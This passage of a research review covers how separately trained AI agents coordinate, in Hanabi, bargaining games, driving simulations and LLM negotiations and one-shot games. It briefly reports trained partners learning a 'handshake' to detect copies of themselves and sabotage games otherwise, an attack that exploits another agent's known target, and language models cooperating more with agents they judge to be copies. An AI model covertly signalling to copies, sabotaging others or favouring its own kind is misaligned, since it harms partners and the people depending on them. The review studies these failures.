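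They also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. A perfect score is 25. The relabellings were swaps of the cards' colours, which leave the game unchanged. For each method, they trained twelve agents and then paired them. In one variant, they also trained the agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

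| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base method with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Base method with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base method with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a developer looking only at those would have no reason to prefer one method. The failures came from private codes. One agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

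The drop may not be due to seeds alone, because the twelve agents also used four different network designs. A self-play agent from earlier work scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, though Hu and colleagues had picked it for its high cross-play score. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with this agent, averaging 9.15, and one with the best Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75.

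Other-Play still assumes that the partner was trained by a similar method, though not that it has a similar policy. In the lever game, an Other-Play agent chooses the 0.9 lever, which an agent trained by self-play never does, so an Other-Play agent paired with one would get nothing. Other-Play also assumes that both agents receive the same reward, so it does not protect against a naive belief.

Researchers can now describe the problem to a coding agent. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) asks a coding agent for a Hanabi policy that will work with independently written partners, and warns it against private conventions. It also tells the agent that it can measure self-play but not cross-play while working.

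### Agents that favour different outcomes

Agents trained with different ideas of a fair compromise come closer to a naive equilibrium. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, uses a lopsided battle of the sexes in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach gives the higher total, but Stravinsky gives the more equal outcome.

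Some agents were trained to maximise the total payoff and others to avoid unequal payoffs. Each agent learned a cooperative policy based on its own standard and a punishment policy, which it switched to when its partner departed from the cooperative policy. The agents then played repeatedly for 100 steps.

| Standard of player 1 | Standard of player 2 | Average payoffs in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
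| Highest total | Highest total | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Equality | Equality | 2.00, 2.00 |
| Highest total | Equality | 0.00, 0.00 |

If we treat each agent's standard as its objective, the last row is a naive equilibrium under the common-payoff belief. Each agent trained only with partners that shared its standard, so it treats a partner with a different standard as a cheat. As a result, both agents get nothing even though they are trying to cooperate.

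The zeros follow almost directly from the design, since one agent insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky. A second experiment is more informative because nobody chose the agents' standards. Stastny and colleagues used LOLA, a method in which each agent tries to steer its partner's learning. Forty runs with identical rewards mostly ended near one of three outcomes: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternation between them. Players from the same run averaged 2.69 and 1.34, while players from different runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70, so disagreement between runs roughly halved their payoffs.

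Letting the agents talk first helps, but it gives each agent a reason to accept only the standard it prefers. In a simple protocol, each agent announces which standards it will accept, and the pair picks at random from those that both accept. If both agents accept either standard, player 1 averages 3 and player 2 averages 1.5. But player 1 can raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the highest total, and player 2 can raise its payoff to 2 by accepting only equality. If both do this, they get nothing. When agents differ only in convention, as in the lever game, they lose nothing by accepting every option.

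*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) reports that agents do better in such bargaining problems if their policies can follow different norms in different circumstances. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that pairs of different language models often outperformed pairs of the same model when their goals conflicted.

### Training with partners that have other rewards

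A developer can also train an agent with partners that don't fully share its objective. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) introduces hidden-utility self-play, which represents a partner's quirks as an extra reward that the agent can't see. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) describe the procedure in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*. For each partner, the program draws a random hidden reward for certain events in the game and adds it to the ordinary reward. It trains the partner together with a second agent that learns a best response to it, and adds the pair to a pool. The final agent then learns to adapt to the partners in the pool.

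In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, a hidden reward might make one cook fetch all the plates, even when the other is standing next to them. An agent trained only with copies of itself would not expect this. The 2023 experiments found that agents trained with hidden-reward partners helped people more than the comparison agents did. The method's main drawbacks are that designers must know the game well enough to choose the events and that training a varied pool of partners takes a lot of computing. The partners also still receive the ordinary reward, so despite their odd habits, their goals overlap with the agent's.

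Some designers deliberately train partners to be incompatible with each other, by rewarding each new partner for scoring well with copies of itself and badly with the rest of the pool. Loo and colleagues note that such partners can learn a handshake, using their first few moves to detect whether they are playing with a copy and sabotaging the game if they are not. This makes them poor practice, since a partner with an unusual convention would still try to win. Loo and colleagues prevent this by also training each partner with copies of itself from positions that arose in games with other partners in the pool.

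More recent work also varies rewards, mainly to make training partners more diverse. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) does this by altering rewards randomly. It also distinguishes cross-play between runs of one algorithm from cross-play between different algorithms. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether methods for coordinating with strangers are robust to implementation details. One could test naive beliefs directly by training two agents in self-play with different rewards, pairing them, and comparing their payoffs with those of agents trained together from the start.

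An agent can also come to rely on the procedure used to generate its training partners. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), agents trained with partners that had human-like mental limits relied on this procedure less than agents trained with two established kinds of partner population. But the new agents did only about as well as the others with partners from procedures that neither group had trained with.

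### Inferring a partner's goal

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents Self Other-Modeling, a method in which an agent uses its own network to infer a partner's goal, and tests it in three small games on a grid.

In the coin game, each agent has a secret colour. The team gains by collecting coins of either agent's colour and loses by collecting coins of a third. Agents that used the method collected more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Agents that only predicted their partner's next move were right about half the time, but they collected their partner's colour and the third colour equally often. In a contest for scarce ingredients, agents that used the method won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against agents that didn't. Across the three games, agents that used the method correctly inferred the other agent's goal in roughly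 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

The advantage was smaller in the third game, where one agent must stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to its goal. An agent can use its own policy to interpret its partner only if it has learned both roles. The agents eventually learned both, but they took longer to identify each other's goals, and by then much of the episode was over.

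The method can fail in other ways. The agent can only find goals that its network accepts as input, so a robot that had only carried meals might decide that a linen robot was heading for another patient's table. In Hanabi, where agents from separate runs use different codes for the same goal, an agent that interprets its partner's moves by its own policy might mistake an unfamiliar code for an unfamiliar goal. The paper leaves to future work partners with other reward functions or strategies, and partners that the agent has not trained with.

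### Anticipating how a partner will learn

Agents with identical rewards can also fail because they make wrong assumptions about how their partner learns. Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation*, study two agents that each choose between two actions. Both get a reward α if their actions match and a lower reward k if they don't, so each loses g = α − k when they fail to match.

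Simple learners adjust their policies to their partner's current behaviour. "Look-ahead" learners adjust to where they expect their partner to be after its next update, and LOLA learners also try to influence that update. How far ahead they look is a number η, called the prediction length. Bighashdel and colleagues prove that look-ahead learners can end up mismatched if

g > 1/(2η)

and LOLA learners if

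g > 1/(4η)

Simple learners avoid this for any g, apart from starting points that balance exactly between the two actions.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and η is 0.5. Then g is 2, which is above both thresholds. Agent 1 starts by choosing the first action 80 per cent of the time, and agent 2 starts at 21 per cent. Simple learners would move toward each other and eventually both settle on the first action. If both agents look ahead, agent 1 expects agent 2 to jump to 81 per cent, so it chooses the first action more often. Agent 2 expects agent 1 to drop to 22 per cent, so it chooses the first action less often. They end up choosing opposite actions every time, and each still expects the other to switch.

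The cause is that each agent anticipates the other's update but assumes that the other doesn't do the same, which is nearly the reverse of assuming that the partner is a copy. The agents' adjustments to each other shrink the gap between their probabilities at a rate of 2g, while look-ahead widens it at a rate of 4ηg². Above the threshold, the widening effect is stronger. LOLA agents also try to steer each other, which doubles the rate of widening and halves the threshold.

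Simple learners don't always do better. In one game with three actions, two of the actions pay 10 if both agents choose the same one, but the agents are penalized if one chooses the first and the other chooses the second. The third action is safe but pays only 2. As the penalty grew, simple learners increasingly settled on the safe action. Bighashdel and colleagues avoided both problems by making one agent a leader and the other a follower that adjusts to the leader's plan. But somebody has to assign those roles, which is difficult if the agents come from different developers.

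### A driving study in which strangers did as well as copies

Agents trained separately are not always incompatible. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that imitates human drivers in one city and adapted it by self-play on maps of another. Each simulated car gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. Training also penalises the policy for deviating from the original human-like one. The method raised the share of cars that reached their destination in Singapore from 42 per cent to between 87 and 94 per cent, depending on the stage of training.

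Wang and colleagues then tested five separately trained versions in every combination, at 48 stages of training across three transfers between cities. At the most successful stage in Singapore, 94.3 per cent of cars reached their destination in both self-play and cross-play. The self-play and cross-play rates never differed by more than half a percentage point.

Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the shared human-like starting point. All five versions began with the same habits, and the penalty kept them close to those habits, so they had little chance to invent private conventions. The agents in the Hanabi experiment had no common model to follow. The explanation is plausible, and cross-play between drivers trained from scratch would test it. Such drivers reached about 99 per cent success in self-play but moved less like human drivers.

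The task may also leave little room for conventions to clash. The map fixes which side of the road cars drive on, a choice that separate runs might otherwise settle differently. Cars also see each other and react ten times a second, whereas the lever players get one try. In the transfer from Boston to Singapore, only 0.7 per cent of episodes after training involved collisions. A further 6.5 per cent of cars ran out of time without crashing or leaving the road, and some may have been stuck in standoffs.

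The five versions also had identical reward functions, each applied to the car's own destination. A driver that assumed the others were its own type was therefore correct, so the study doesn't show how it would cope with drivers that have other priorities. In the lane-change simulations by Khan and colleagues, cars that misjudged each other's preferred position sometimes got stuck side by side.

In another test, a single trained car drove among recorded human traffic, and its success rate fell somewhat. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to merge and yield in ways that rely on others responding in kind. However, the recorded cars couldn't respond, so this test was harder than driving among live drivers.

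### Developers who agree on the goal

Developers who agree on what their agents should achieve can still deploy incompatible agents. Suppose the two robot makers agree that meals and linen should go first equally often, which would give each robot an average of 2.5. A's maker trains its robots to let meals go first in odd-numbered encounters and linen in even-numbered ones, and B's maker trains its robots to do the reverse. Both rules are fair, and each works perfectly within its own fleet. When the fleets meet, both robots drive on in odd-numbered encounters and both back up in even-numbered ones, so each averages 0.5.

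Agents may also start with different estimates of something they can't observe. Suppose one agent can threaten another, and the target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. The target should give in if it thinks the threatener is more than 20 per cent likely to be committed to following through. If the threatener believes the target's estimate is 30 per cent, it will commit itself and make the threat. If the estimate is actually 10 per cent, the target will refuse and the threatener will carry out the threat, harming both. If the threatener had known the target's estimate, it would have expected a refusal and had no reason to make the threat.

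Two companies that can't share their training methods may still manage to agree on a rule for their agents' most dangerous encounters. One objection overlooks such limited agreements. It holds that developers who could agree on every convention and starting estimate might as well deploy a single system. If they can't, the problem is just that an agent doesn't know who its partner is, and the objection sensibly advises designers to build agents that cope with unfamiliar partners. Stastny and colleagues call for research on limited agreements, and Other-Play shows how little developers may need to agree on when the agents' rewards are the same. When rewards differ, each developer can gain by insisting on a rule that favours its own agent, as in the concert game.

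In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that standard AI training treats the world, including other agents, as something that doesn't react to the system being trained. After deployment, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt, and the result depends on which of several possible equilibria they reach together. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing systems with partners that adapt. Self-play avoids part of this criticism because the partner changes throughout training, but it changes only in the same way as the agent.

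## Experiments with language model agents

A language model agent gets its objective from its prompt, so experimenters can give two agents different private goals, let them talk, and then ask what either seems to want. Li and colleagues did this with negotiations, and their study comes closest to testing for naive beliefs in language models.

### The negotiation audit

Li and colleagues generated 40 scenarios, each about a job offer or a supply contract. The two sides have to agree on one of five levels for each of five issues. Each side has a private table that divides 100 points among the issues. Two issues each matter much more to one side than to the other, so both sides can gain by trading them. The sides care equally about a third issue but want opposite things. They want the same level on the fourth, "compatible" issue, and the fifth matters little to either side.

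Agents from two model families negotiated each scenario four times, swapping roles and being either told to describe their priorities truthfully or allowed to mislead. They reached a deal in 96.2 per cent of the 160 negotiations. But 76.6 per cent of the deals missed the level that both sides most wanted on the compatible issue. A deal picked at random from those that both sides would accept misses it 75.2 per cent of the time, so the agents did no better than chance on this issue.

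Li and colleagues then froze the transcripts so that their later questions could not change the evidence. They asked a model nine versions of a questionnaire for each side of each negotiation, for a total of 2,880 probes.

In the projection test, the model reads a negotiation transcript as an outsider with its own stake in deals of this kind, and reports what one of the negotiators cares about most. The outsider's payoff table matches that negotiator's in one version and is inverted in the other. The transcript is identical in both, so a model that relied only on the transcript would give the same answer both times. The model named the right priority 66.6 per cent of the time with matching payoffs and 51.6 per cent with inverted ones, a difference of 15.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 10.9 to 19.1). Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone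 made a difference of 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior made no difference.

The two accuracy figures would result if the reader copied its own top priority 15 per cent of the time and otherwise judged from the transcript with 61 per cent accuracy. Breitmoser estimated projection among human bidders at about 0.5, though with a different kind of task and model.

The negotiators did not fully hold the naive belief either. Li and colleagues gave the two sides different top priorities in every scenario, so a negotiator that assumed its partner shared its top priority would always have been wrong. The negotiators' answers were right 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

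### What the agents projected

An agent with the common-payoff belief would be wrong about what its partner wanted on most issues but right about the compatible one. However, the agents recognised that issue as compatible only 36.9 per cent of the time. The outside reader's payoffs made little difference on this issue, which it recognised as compatible 34.1 per cent of the time with matching payoffs and 35.3 per cent with inverted ones.

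A weak same-type belief fits these results better. Like the job candidate who expected a fight over salary, the reader seems to have assumed that others shared its priorities but not its preferred outcomes. Li and colleagues compare the missed deals to the incompatibility bias in people, who often assume a conflict where none exists. But agents that ignored the compatible issue would also have done about as well as chance.

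The agents also showed a hint of information projection. When asked what their partners thought the agents' top priority was, they named their true top priority 68.8 per cent of the time. The partners had identified it only 51.2 per cent of the time, so the agents overestimated how well their partners understood them.

The study doesn't establish what caused the 15-point shift. The reader may believe that others want what it wants, or the numbers in its own table may just draw its attention to certain issues. Showing the reader the same table, but labelled as an unrelated third party's, could separate these explanations. The shift may also be partly reasonable, because the reader wasn't told that the two negotiators' priorities always differed. By Dawes's argument about samples of one, a reader that doesn't know how priorities vary has some reason to treat its own as evidence about others'.

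A single model answered all the probes, so the size of the shift may differ in other models. We can't tell how much projection harmed the deals. Pairs that understood each other better than the median pair got the compatible issue right in 26.7 per cent of deals, compared with 18.8 per cent for the rest. But Li and colleagues measured this understanding after the negotiations and did not manipulate it. They suggest making an agent write down a guess about its partner before it sees its own payoffs. If deals then improved, that would be much better evidence that projection caused the losses.

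### False consensus

*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) provides earlier evidence of projection in language models. It used four stories from the 1977 experiments on the false-consensus effect in people. In one, students vote on whether to write their term papers alone or in groups of three. The models tended to choose the same option every time, which left no opposing choices for comparison, so Choi and colleagues told each model which option it had chosen. The model, playing a student, then estimated how many people would agree.

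The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimate for an option was when the model had supposedly chosen that option itself.

| | Term paper | Supermarket | Traffic ticket | Space research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.9 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| People in 1977 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 17.2 |

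Twelve of the models' sixteen gaps were statistically significant. The models' gaps averaged about 11 points, compared with 19 for people, and varied far more from story to story than people's did.

These estimates don't look like stable beliefs. When Choi and colleagues added an argument against the assigned choice to the supermarket story, the gap reversed for all four models, from 25.5 to −29.5 for Claude 3 Opus. Adding an irrelevant paragraph raised Llama 2's gap from 1 to 37. A model that had formed a view of other people should not change it so much in response to unrelated text.

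The use of famous stories is another possible weakness, because a model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment and how subjects are expected to respond. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this with a classic conformity experiment, in which everyone else in a group gives the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never gave the group's answer when the prompt left the experiment unnamed, but did so 83.3 per cent of the time when the prompt named it. This gives only limited reason to doubt the 2024 results, because Bose did not test false consensus and the textbook version of the task produced no conformity unless the prompt also named the experiment.

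The models that Choi and colleagues tested are now far behind the best ones. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) turns the 1977 questionnaires into a test for AI agents, which makes the experiment easier to repeat. Other work on later models is less direct. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), models gave the same answer about 90 per cent of the time when asked whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would. They may not be mistaken, since a model trained on a great deal of human writing may well share the majority's opinion. By contrast, *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) suggests that models see others as different from themselves, because a model that expected everyone to reason as it does would not rank itself above them.

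### One-shot games between copies

Copies of the same model have good reason to expect each other to reason similarly. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. Thirteen models each played single-round games against copies of themselves, without communicating. Every agent saw the full payoff table and was told in the prompt that the other player was the same model.

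A score of 1 means the players got the highest total payoff in the table, and −1 means they got the lowest. A score of 0 is the Nash benchmark, which is the total at the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. This benchmark is easy to beat in some games. In the battle of the sexes between Ana and Ben, it is the total at the equilibrium in which they miss each other more than half the time, and meeting at either venue scores 1.

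Gemini 3.5 Flash got the best possible total in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna got at least close to it in four. Luna did worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and the battle of the sexes, with scores of 0.47 to 0.60, but still beat the benchmark. Most of the other eleven models, all small and open-weight, beat the benchmark modestly when the best outcome required both players to do the same thing.

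They did much worse in games that reward players for choosing different actions, where several scored below −0.5. In the simplest such game, with two actions and no payoff for matching, a score of −0.5 means that the copies chose the same action three times out of four, compared with half the time if they had tossed coins. Gemma 4 e4B also scored −0.88 in the battle of the sexes, close to the −1 that Ana and Ben would get if each always went to their own favourite. That looks like a naive equilibrium, but a false belief about what the other wanted is an unlikely cause, because the players could see each other's payoffs.

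Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the eleven small models in teams of two or three. When the models had three actions to choose from, most of their scores were below the benchmark. The researchers left out Gemini and GPT because of the cost, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

Every agent in that experiment knew it was facing a copy, so the experiment can't show whether this knowledge helped. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models questions such as "name a city". When they rewarded players for giving the same answer, copies of a model matched 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. When they rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27 per cent of the time and people 4 per cent. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy or a person changed what it wrote about the other player but had little effect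 on the results. Copies therefore seem to succeed in matching games mainly because they have the same habits, and they may not need to know that they are copies.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, habit leads both copies to defect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, eight of nine models defected almost every time when the prompt didn't mention similarity. When the prompt stated how similarly the other agent made decisions, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent, while GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.

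Some of this trust was misplaced. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that supposedly came from dice or coin tosses. When five models from four developers judged their similarity to one another from written answers and reasoning, they gave high ratings even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. This mistake earned them more points on average. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 2 points and mutual defection gave each 1. The agents averaged 1.62 points with their own ratings, compared with 1.02 with scores based on how often their exam answers agreed. They misjudged their similarity but not each other's objectives, since they were told in the prompt that each player was trying to maximise its own points.

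### Agents that take turns

Agents with different objectives can fall short of their goals even without beliefs about each other. *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) studies two agents that take turns revising a shared estimate. Each agent moves the estimate partway toward its own fixed target.

Suppose two programs take turns adjusting a thermostat, one with a target of 18 degrees and the other with a target of 22. If they make small corrections of equal strength, the temperature settles near 20, and each misses its target by 2 degrees. If the first program corrects three times as strongly, the temperature settles near 19, so the first misses by 1 degree and the second by 3. Doubling the distance between the targets doubles both errors. In the paper, the estimate has many dimensions, and an agent may correct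 strongly in some directions and weakly in others.

This is not a naive equilibrium. Each agent's rule depends only on the current estimate and its own target, so there is no belief to correct. Even if each agent knew the other's target, the two would still disagree about the temperature.

One agent can also fully achieve its goal at the other's expense. If the second program resets the thermostat to 22 at every turn, it always ends its turn with no error, while the first never reaches 18. Cosentino and colleagues work out the general version of this attack, which requires knowing the victim's target and how it corrects errors. The attack succeeded both with small networks trained for the task and with GPT-5-mini. But the prompt gave GPT-5-mini the formula for each correction, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a language model would behave if it chose its own approach.

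An agent that can change its target can help instead. If the first program moves the thermostat from 22 to 20, and the second knows that the first always moves it halfway to its target, the second can infer that the target is 18 and set the thermostat there. Cosentino and colleagues prove that a helper can do the same in their model if it knows how strongly its partner corrects in each direction.

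### Models from different developers

Mistaking another developer's model for a copy would matter most where models behave very differently, as they do in some games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models from seven providers in 38 games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. The provider was the best predictor of how much a model cooperated, but cooperation rose sevenfold across generations of Google's models and fell 33-fold across OpenAI's.

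Models that share a goal often work well together even when they come from different developers. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, programs written by different companies' coding agents remained compatible in a cooking game and a card game, and GPT-6 Astra paired with Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest. Some mixed pairs still did worse than pairs of copies. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from Hanabi, the card game in which reinforcement learning agents from separate runs did badly together. Teams that mixed Grok 3 Mini with o4-mini scored between teams made up of only one of the two models.

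Pairs of different models still have some trouble with conventions. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, without communication, models coordinate better when they come from the same family. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), pairs of models had to solve a maze together. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. In an example where o3 spoke second, it partly copied its partner's way of describing the maze and stopped trying to agree on a complete map.

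None of these mixed-pair tests isolates the naive belief that others share one's objectives. Li and colleagues came closer by pairing two model families with different private goals, but they tested for projection in an outside reader rather than in the paired models.

Li and colleagues also warn that such failures would be hard to notice in deployed systems. A user would see a polite negotiation that ended in a deal, and neither the transcript nor a satisfaction rating would show that both sides could have done better. The researchers recommend comparing each deal with all possible deals, but this requires knowing both sides' private payoffs, which competing companies have little reason to share.
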